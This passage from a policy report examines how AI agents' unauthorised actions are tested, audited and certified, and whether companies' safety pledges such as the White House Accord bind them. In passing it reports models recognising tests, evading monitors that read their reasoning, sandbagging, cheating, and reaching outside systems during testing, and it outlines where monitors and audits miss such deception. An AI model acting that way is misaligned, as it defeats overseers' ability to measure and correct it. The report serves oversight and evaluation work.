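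The standard also needs a maximum failure rate. No finite number of tests can show that an agent never fails, so a company couldn't prove that it met a limit of zero. Suppose the standard requires a failure rate below 0.1%, or one task in a thousand. A company whose agents handle a million tasks a day for customers could meet that standard while its agents took nearly 1,000 unauthorised actions a day. Customers might tolerate this if the agents only opened the wrong calendar, but not if they deleted medical records, so a standard would probably need lower limits for worse failures.

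Finally, the company needs a decision rule, such as "we will not release the agent unless it completes a set number of test tasks without an unauthorised action". The company should fix the rule, including the number of tasks, before testing starts.

### How many clean trials are enough?

If an agent fails a proportion *p* of its tasks, and each outcome is independent of the others, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that fails 0.1% of its tasks has about a 90% chance of completing 100 without a failure, so 100 successes in a row are very weak evidence that an agent fails less often than that.

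The tester wants to run enough trials that an agent at the limit would probably fail at least once. Statisticians often take "probably" to mean 95% of the time, which leaves a 5% chance that the agent passes by luck. The number of clean trials needed is then:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 0.1%, this formula gives about 2,995 trials. It gives 299 for 1% and almost 30,000 for 0.01%, so a limit ten times as strict takes about ten times as many trials. By the same formula, if an agent completes 25 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 11%. A company that reports "no unauthorised actions in testing" therefore tells the public very little unless it also gives the number of trials.

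The 95% means that an agent at or above the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being safe.

This test also rejects many agents that meet the standard. An agent with a failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tasks without a failure. An agent would need a failure rate of about one in 28,000 to pass nine times out of ten. The tester could allow one failure, but would then need about 4,740 tasks for the same confidence.

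Repeated testing causes the opposite problem. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of passing the 299-trial test. If the company runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 64%. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers adjust an agent after it fails, test it again and report the run that passed, although the adjustments may have made no difference. Anyone who checks the result therefore needs to know about every run.

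The formula also assumes that the tester notices every failure. AISI uses a language model as an automated monitor to read all of a model's reasoning and actions. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and compared it with examples of cheating that people had identified. They still treat the rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. In similar work that NIST published, people checked each reported case of successful cheating, but the researchers could not rule out that their tool had overlooked others. If a monitor catches four failures out of five and misses the rest at random, the tester needs 3,744 clean trials instead of 2,995 to support the 0.1% claim. In practice the misses are unlikely to be random, since subtle violations are harder to spot.

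### Comparing agents on the same test

Suppose an outside laboratory runs three companies' agents through the same 25 scenarios, many times each, and finds that agent A cheats in 1% of runs, agent B in 4% and agent C in 50%.

A standard could use figures like these, because an outsider has counted the same behaviour in every company's models. But it would also need to set a limit. With a limit of 5%, A and B would pass and C would fail, while all three would fail if the limit were 0.1%.

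Using only 25 scenarios also limits what the percentages can show. An agent that behaves well in a scenario once will probably behave well in it again, so repeated runs are not independent. In the extreme case, if an agent always did the same thing in a given scenario, a thousand runs would contain no more information than 25. Even a perfect score would then show only that the agent's failure rate across all such scenarios was below about 11%. The laboratory's figures would be good evidence that agent A cheats far less than agent C, but much weaker evidence that A's rate in ordinary use is close to 1%.

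### When tests differ from real use

The calculation treats the test tasks as a random sample of the tasks that customers will give the agent. Before release, a company can only guess what those tasks will be. An agent that stays within its permissions in a simulated office may behave differently in a hospital, where it has wider access and takes instructions from a hurried doctor. Tests can also be easier than the situations they are supposed to imitate. NIST describes "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a task by finding information that it would not have in the real situation, so the tester overestimates what the agent can do.

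Some models also show signs of recognising tests. OpenAI reported more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to passages from its technical report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). In some tests, Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, 2,995 clean trials show only how it behaves when tested, and another 10,000 of the same kind would not show how it behaves outside tests.

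A model may behave differently when it is being tested, and testers have partial ways to deal with this. They can make the tests look more like ordinary work, study the model's internal workings for signs that it is holding back, or compare the test results with records of real use. An outsider can try to write realistic tests without the company's help, but needs the company's permission to study the model's internal workings or the records of how customers use it.

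### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets stated requirements. In *first-party* assessment, a company checks its own work, as when a developer runs 2,995 trials on its own agent. In *second-party* assessment, a customer or someone acting for the customer checks the work. For example, a hospital might try the agent on a copy of its own records system before buying it. In *third-party* assessment, a body independent of both the company and the customer checks the work.

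Developers know their own agents best and can run many trials cheaply, but they also want to release the product. A hospital buying an agent has no such motive and knows exactly how it will use the agent. However, it probably can't examine the underlying model, and a small customer has little power to demand changes. An independent assessor can compare several companies and save each customer from repeating the same work. The value of the assessment depends on what the company lets the assessor see and on whether the assessor can afford to lose business by reporting bad results.

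When a third party formally confirms that something meets a standard, it usually issues a certificate. ISO and IEC write standards but don't certify anyone against them. Companies pay separate certification bodies to do that. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, assess whether a certifier is competent and impartial enough to do a particular kind of work. In 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for organisations that certify AI management systems. A certifier without accreditation may still do a good job, but the customer has to trust that it will.

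### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

To certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI risks, auditors first read its policies and plans. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether the company follows those policies and plans. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year.

The certificate shows that, at the time of the audit, the company had a working system for identifying AI risks, deciding what to do about them and assigning responsibility. It doesn't show that any model passed a particular test. Since companies set their own risk criteria, one could decide to accept unauthorised actions in 1% of tasks, justify that in writing, and keep its certificate with an agent that takes such actions in 0.9% of them. Another could set a limit of 0.1% and ignore test results showing 0.9%. The auditors should object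 to the second company because it broke its own rules, even though its agent is no worse.

Each certificate also has a scope. A developer could certify the management of its customer service product, leave out the training of its most advanced models, and still truthfully advertise that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. To judge whether the certificate is relevant, a customer has to read the scope statement and find out which of the standard's controls the company left out.

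A certificate can also go out of date, since a developer may replace its main model several times in three years. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that each certificate should name the model version, safety settings and means of deployment it covers, and should lapse or drop to a lower grade when any of these changes materially. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year. They would also look again after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for the model's day-to-day behaviour. The paper acknowledges that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

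### How much an auditor needs to see

The research institute AVERI published *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026, with co-authors at many other organisations. The paper's main proposal is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company says, and at the highest she assumes that the company may be trying to deceive her.

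| Level | Time | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, by sending it queries with some safety filters on or off; an overview of its safeguards; written statements and interviews with key staff | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
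| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | All models and training data in full; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers |
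| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure; the hardware itself; buildings and staff at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied encryption |

A level 1 auditor could test the requirement on unauthorised actions by running her own 2,995 tasks on the version the company gave her. If she found no failures, she could report that. But she would be trusting the company that customers get the same version, and that it had told her about all its earlier tests.

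At level 2 she would compare statistical "signatures" of the tested model and the one customers use. She would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and read its release records to see whether managers followed the decision rule. She would also use her access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit of this depth to catch companies that pick out favourable results, such as the one good run out of 20. It might not catch a company that kept a whole project secret.

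A level 3 auditor would watch release decisions as managers made them. Level 4 was designed with arms control in mind, for situations such as a safety agreement between the United States and China, in which neither side would accept the other's word.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote, some recent assessments had reached level 1, and they expected level 2 to be practical by the middle of 2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027 if large investments began soon. They estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels, though they call these figures very uncertain. These sums are small for a leading developer, so the main obstacles to level 2 are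 probably confidentiality and a shortage of qualified people.

Companies reasonably worry that an auditor with deep access could leak trade secrets, or details of how testers got a model to help with a weapon. Other industries deal with this by having auditors work on the company's premises, on monitored devices, or in separate teams that each see only part of the material. Software can also help. Anthropic and AISI have tried PySyft, which lets two parties run an evaluation while protecting what each wants to keep private, but so far only on small systems that no customer uses. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them in advance can train its model to answer them.

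If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. This rule is useful because a company could otherwise get a cleaner report by showing the auditor less.

An auditor with better access still needs a standard to compare the company with. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against their own policies, the relevant regulations and the industry's best practices, and acknowledge that auditing needs meaningful standards to work. Frontier developers set few numerical limits on severe risks, so a level 3 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company had followed its own policy, even if that policy was weak.

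### Who pays the auditor

In most industries, the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor. Contracts can forbid payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems elsewhere. They wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. At level 3 and above, they would require someone other than the company to pay for the audit.

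Until then, they suggest rules borrowed largely from financial auditing. Lead auditors should own no shares in the companies they audit, people should wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm, and firms should keep auditing separate from consulting. Firms should also avoid depending on a single client. Other fields often limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but there are so few frontier developers that this may not work for AI. A firm that served five of them equally, and nobody else, would get 20% of its fees from each. The authors suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that firms could take on other kinds of client. They also note that many of the best-qualified people hold shares in the developers, so strict rules could leave too few auditors.

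One of the authors works at UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, and two work at the AI Underwriting Company. Businesses like these could gain if audits became routine. The case for outside checks doesn't depend on who employs the authors, but this possible gain is a reason for caution about their forecasts of how soon the deeper audits will be practical.

A regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself. The auditors would then have no client to please, although they would depend on the regulator's judgment about whom to appoint.

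### Government testers

A government laboratory needs no fees from the companies it tests. In the United States, the obvious candidate to do this testing is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It used to be called CAISI, and before that the AI Safety Institute. Companies have voluntarily given it access to their models. Brundage and colleagues credit CAISSI and its British counterpart, AISI, with finding, before release, safety problems that developers then fixed.

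CAISSI's independence from the White House is now in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier.

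Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House arrangement was informal, according to its November report for ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre had no permanent leader. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

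Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or withhold the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, which would pay for just ten level 2 audits at the price Brundage and colleagues suggest.

Neither news report gives an example of anyone changing a test result, and both rely on unnamed sources for the new reporting lines. But an official responsible for promoting American AI has reasons to want good results, and one in a dispute with a particular company may want bad ones. Outside experts can look for signs of either bias only if CAISSI publishes its methods and findings.

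### Grading companies from outside

Outsiders can also judge companies without special access. The best-known attempt is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, publishes about twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Much of the evidence came from public documents and benchmark results, and five companies also answered a survey. Seven experts then graded the companies in each area from A to F against what they considered good performance, and the institute averaged their grades.

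| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

An index like this is useful for finding what companies have failed to publish and when they have changed their promises. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. The reviewers also criticised xAI for having no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions. These findings didn't require confidential documents, but a customer comparing nine companies would struggle to gather them all herself.

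Outside reviewers find it much harder to check whether a company does what it has published. If a developer left out 19 runs when it announced that its agent had completed 2,995 trials without an unauthorised action, reviewers could praise it for the announcement but could not look for the missing runs.

The grades also depend partly on how open a company is. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The four companies that didn't answer it took the bottom four places. Careless companies may also be secretive, or these companies may do good work in private that the reviewers could not see. Readers can't tell which from the scores. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, which is better evidence of its views on policy than of how safe its products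 are.

The method may suit companies in some countries better than those in others. In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute cautioned that it scored companies on practices such as self-governance and information sharing, which are much less common in Chinese corporate culture. China already had regulations for advanced AI, so its companies relied less on rules of their own.

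Small differences between the letter grades mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 earned a C, and 2.3 would have earned a C+. If all seven reviewers graded all six areas and every grade counted equally, about three of the 42 grades would have had to be one step higher. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed or disagreed widely. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too wide for a few slightly different grades to explain, but the letter grades are not a good reason to choose between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

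A C+ rates a company's overall conduct and does not correspond to any requirement in a standard. A court or customer that wanted to know whether Anthropic had met a particular duty would have to check the evidence for the relevant indicator.

### Britain's plans for auditors and access

Britain has set out to build a market for independent checks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The department counted more than 524 companies in the British assurance market and estimated that they added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It thought that contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to adopting AI. However, independent firms made up a relatively small part of the market and faced many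 obstacles.

The department hoped that a larger supply of trustworthy assessors would give businesses the confidence to buy AI systems. This could help a hospital choose between two office agents, because both suppliers would want its business and so have a reason to agree to an assessment. It would do less about a frontier developer that did not want anyone to examine its unreleased models, because a bigger market does not give auditors the right to examine them. The roadmap also dates from Keir Starmer's government, which ended in 2026.

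The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated on these missing powers when it reviewed Britain's arrangements in November 2026. The ten gaps it identified include the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of statutory powers to get access to models. AISI has the expertise to test frontier models but is not a regulator. It depends on companies' cooperation for access to models and information about incidents. If it disagrees with a company about a model's safety, nothing guarantees that the company will act on its assessment.

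The committee therefore listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment as a separate problem from access. If AISI had only a right of access, it could run its own trials on an unreleased agent and find that it took unauthorised actions in 2% of tasks, but it couldn't stop the company from releasing it. The government might not learn about those failures until customers did if it had the power to stop releases but no right of access.

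Even together, the two powers would have limits. The committee noted that most of the leading models are developed by companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a large developer might agree in order to keep its British customers. But that condition would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download, or one that its developer uses only internally and abroad.

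## Do the pledges that companies sign bind them?

The powers the House of Commons committee wants for Britain would require legislation. The United States has no federal law on the safety of frontier AI, and the White House has instead asked leading companies to sign promises. The most recent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Such a promise rarely binds a company by itself, but it can gain legal force if the company misleads customers or investors about it or writes it into a contract.

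### What the six companies signed

President Donald Trump signed the Accord with the leaders of six companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump posted the document on Truth Social, his social network. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.

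webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text at length. The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They should cover cyber security and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
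2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

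Each layer is meant to catch failures in the ones before it. Suppose a company runs a monitor that should stop an agent from leaving its test environment. If engineers switch the monitor off to speed up their work, the internal team should notice. If managers ignore the team, the auditor can tell the board. The worry that managers will ignore warnings is realistic. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored its staff's concerns about security for months before its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

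The companies did not promise that their controls would reach any particular level. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a company could install a weak monitor, run it as planned and get a good report. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same limitation.

The companies were already taking some of the measures in some form, or had previously committed to them, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

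Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding", a phrase CBS News used in its headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. He also called it "almost like a constitution". Courts can enforce much of a constitution, but Duball reported that nobody had announced a way to enforce the Accord. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Within a week he had chosen four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

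### The deadlines

The Accord itself contained no dates. On 3 December 2026, after a meeting between the task force and the companies, the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

| Step | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
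| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Convene independent board members to check compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

These commitments are much easier to check than a promise of "robust" controls, because a company will either have hired an auditor by New Year's Day or not. But the companies set no date for the auditor to finish, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 30 December for an audit that starts in the summer. The Accord also does not specify how much the auditor may see. Either a few weeks of querying a model or several years of access to every record in the company would satisfy it.

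The standards due in January are internal to each company, so the six companies could write different standards, and each could set its minimum at whatever it already does. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to work on shared standards and best practices, which may make their internal standards more alike, but that work has no deadline.

The board review is only an aim, so a company whose committee first meets in March will have missed a target but will not have broken a promise.

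### Is the Accord a contract?

American courts generally enforce a promise as a contract if the parties did not rule out legal consequences, the terms are definite enough to apply, and each side gave something in exchange.

The evidence on intention points strongly against a contract. People can make a contract without thinking about the law, but usually not if they clearly signal that they want no legal effect. Trump's phrase "morally binding" is such a signal. The signatories also wrote in the text that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they would carry them out whether or not anyone required it. It would be odd to write that if they believed the law already required these steps.

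Some of the pledges' terms are definite. A judge could decide whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December, but would struggle to decide whether its controls were "robust". She would also have trouble choosing a remedy, because it is hard to value the government's loss when a company doesn't set up a board committee it promised.

A contract also requires an exchange, and the reported text contains no promise from the president. Trump had said earlier that day that the government would not limit the development of AI, but he said it at a separate event, the launch of a government chatbot, and did not make it conditional on anyone's signature. A lawyer trying to enforce the Accord would do better to argue that the companies exchanged promises with one another. Meta might then sue Google for failing to hire an auditor, though it would still have to overcome the evidence on intention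 and show what loss Google's failure had caused it.

Courts sometimes enforce promises that a company makes to the public. In the 1890s an English company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its "smoke ball" as directed, and that it had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, the Court of Appeal made the company pay a customer who had followed the directions and fallen ill. The advertisement set an exact sum and told people what they had to do to earn it, whereas the Accord does neither.

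Courts are usually less willing to enforce a company's published policies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for research on airline security. Passengers sued, arguing that the airline had broken the privacy policy on its website. A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed the claim in 2004, holding that general statements of policy are not contracts and noting that the passengers had not claimed to have read the policy.

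Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, American courts can also enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and breaking it would be unjust. In the 1980s the Michigan township of Ypsilanti gave General Motors tax relief on a car plant after the company spoke of keeping people employed there. When General Motors decided to move production to Texas, the township sued and won. A state appeals court reversed the decision in 1993 because it saw the company's statements as the usual talk of a business seeking tax relief, not a promise to stay. Ypsilanti lost even though it had given up tax revenue, so a government that gave up nothing in return for the Accord would have an even weaker case.

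### How a pledge can lead to a lawsuit anyway

A company that breaks a pledge may still be legally liable for what it says about the pledge, or for breaching a contract that contains the same promise. Liability can arise in three main ways.

| Legal basis | Who can bring a case | What they have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The company made a claim, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices |
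| Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, which bans fraud in the sale of shares | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or investors who bought or sold the shares | The company made a false or misleading statement about something important, knowingly or recklessly. Investors must also show that they relied on it and lost money because of it |
| A contract that names a standard | Normally only the customer | The contract required the standard, the supplier fell short of it, and the customer lost something as a result |

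The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. It has applied section 5 to voluntary schemes, most clearly in its 2019 decision against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested data from Facebook users. The firm had joined Privacy Shield, a programme for companies that moved personal data from Europe to the United States. It let its membership lapse but kept publicly claiming to take part. Companies did not have to join Privacy Shield, but the commission found the firm's false claim of membership deceptive, along with its methods of collecting data.

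The same reasoning would cover a company that advertised its models as "independently audited under the White House Accord" when it had hired no auditor. It would be harder to apply to a company that hired an auditor in good faith and quietly ended the contract a year later. The FTC would have to show that consumers still believed in the audit and that this belief affected what they bought. The companies wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, which would help the FTC argue that the promise was partly aimed at consumers.

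A first violation of section 5 usually leads to an order to stop, and a company that then breaks the order can face large penalties. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million, without admitting liability, to settle charges that it had broken an earlier FTC order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One charge was that it had misrepresented how far it followed an advertising industry group's code of conduct.

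The main weakness of this route is that the FTC chooses its cases. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, and Duball pointed out that he left out the FTC. Consumers can't sue under section 5 themselves, but many states have similar laws that their attorneys general can enforce, and some let private citizens sue. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court allowed a campaigner to sue Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. California has since limited such suits to people who have lost money or property.

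Investors have a stronger incentive to sue, because a safety scandal can reduce a company's value by billions. But courts distinguish statements of vague ideals from statements of specific fact. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had violated the company's ethics code, and the share price fell. Shareholders argued that the company had misled them by publishing and praising a code that its chief executive was breaking. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017. It called such codes "inherently aspirational", and reasoned that treating them as statements of fact could turn almost any misconduct by an executive into securities fraud.

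The software company SolarWinds had posted a more specific "security statement" on its website, describing its password rules and its limits on who could access its systems. After Russian hackers used its software to break into government agencies, the SEC alleged that managers had known these descriptions were false. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the SEC's case but allowed the part about the website to continue. The SEC dropped the case the following year, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

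Under these decisions, an investor would have little basis to sue over the companies' declaration that each is responsible for developing its technology safely. But an announcement that a board committee had reviewed compliance in January would be a statement of fact, and a company that made it knowing it was false would take a serious legal risk.

The risk is greater when a company first sells shares to the public. Under the Securities Act, people who buy those shares can sue the company over an important false statement in its offering documents without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Anthropic was preparing such a sale when it signed the Accord. According to Duball, the company warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. Such clear warnings make it harder for investors to argue later that a company misled them about the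 danger.

A contract is the most direct way to make a standard binding, because the parties can choose exactly what to require. Shops that accept cards, for example, agree with their payment processors to follow the card industry's data security standard, which a private council writes. The Texas liquor chain Spec's had signed such an agreement when hackers broke into its payment systems, and investigators concluded that it had not been following the standard. The card networks charged its processor, First Data, for the losses, and First Data withheld about $6 million from Spec's. In 2019 a federal appeals court sided with Spec's because the contract, though it required Spec's to follow the standard, did not allow First Data to recover that kind of loss.

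If a hospital's contract for an AI agent requires the supplier to "honour the White House Accord", the supplier can comply by following internal standards that it wrote and can rewrite. The hospital would do better to name a particular edition of ETSI's security standard, or a maximum rate of unauthorised actions and a way to test it, and to state what the supplier must pay if it falls short. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the supplier's standard contract. A patient who didn't sign the contract usually can't sue under it.

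### Have companies kept their earlier pledges?

The best evidence comes from companies' commitments to the Biden White House on safety, security and trust. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording for each, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats and whether it published its models' limitations. They then searched documents that the companies had released by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each. They disagreed on 117, almost a quarter, and settled these in discussion with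 their co-authors. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the pledges. A court would find it hard to enforce a promise if two careful researchers can read the same documents and disagree about whether a company kept it.

The average score was 53.3%, or 16 indicators out of 30. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 44.6%. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the scores partly reflect who chose to sign first and are weak evidence of whether signing changed any company's behaviour.

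Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and Anthropic was the only one to mention a programme against insider threats. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit only the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

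The easiest indicators to meet were those that companies had commercial reasons to satisfy. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which they also do to sell them. The average score for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92.2%, but half the companies made no models that produce either, and the researchers generally gave those companies full marks. The other eight averaged 83.9%.

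A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The eleven companies that scored zero on securing their weights could include some with excellent security and some with almost none. Points also depend on what companies chose to write about themselves. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

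The study is therefore good evidence about disclosure. For nearly half of what they promised, the companies had not disclosed enough for the public to tell whether they had done it, even though most had signed well over a year earlier. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledges, because nobody created a way to monitor them. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and what they would have done anyway.

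The next large set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, did include a promise to publish. At the summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the commitments, including Amazon, Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, and a few others joined later. They were to publish their frontier AI frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anyone can check whether they did by looking at the companies' websites. Ten months after the deadline, a third of the companies still had no framework, by SaferAI's count, and no authority penalised them.

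Two thirds is a better record than one might expect from the White House scores, but publishing a document was the easiest part of the promise. The companies also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. The commitments let them define these thresholds by what a model can do, so they could comply without stating what probability of disaster they would accept. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause, and no outside body was responsible for deciding whether the new policy was consistent with what it had promised in Seoul.

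### Are such pledges worth having?

AI companies have been quicker to make pledges than Congress has been to legislate. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. By the end of September their leaders had signed a promise to prevent this, and they set the first deadlines two months later. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House task force's proposals for legislation.

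Voluntary commitments are also flexible. Wang and colleagues point out that companies can try different ways of meeting them, and can use the same approach in countries with different legal systems. This flexibility is useful while nobody knows which safeguards work best. If one company's auditor finds serious problems by watching release decisions and another's finds nothing by querying a model, lawmakers will learn which kind of audit to require. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the Accord balances regulation with room to innovate, including room to improve safety.

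Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, describes the Accord as "in many ways a positive step" and a path towards a self-regulation standard for frontier AI, but warns that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

A company faces no set penalty for breaking a pledge. Keeping one can be expensive, and a company under pressure from competitors will be tempted to do the cheapest thing that counts. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told reporters that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race between developers would reduce the harm. Wang and colleagues warn that pledges can also make matters worse if they lead the public to believe that companies have dealt with a problem when they have changed nothing.

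Another weakness is that companies choose whether to sign. Amazon and Microsoft made the 2023 pledges but did not sign the Accord, and no Chinese or European developer signed it either. The companies that most need outside checks may be the least likely to volunteer for them. If a signatory slows down to fix a problem, a company that never signed can also overtake it.

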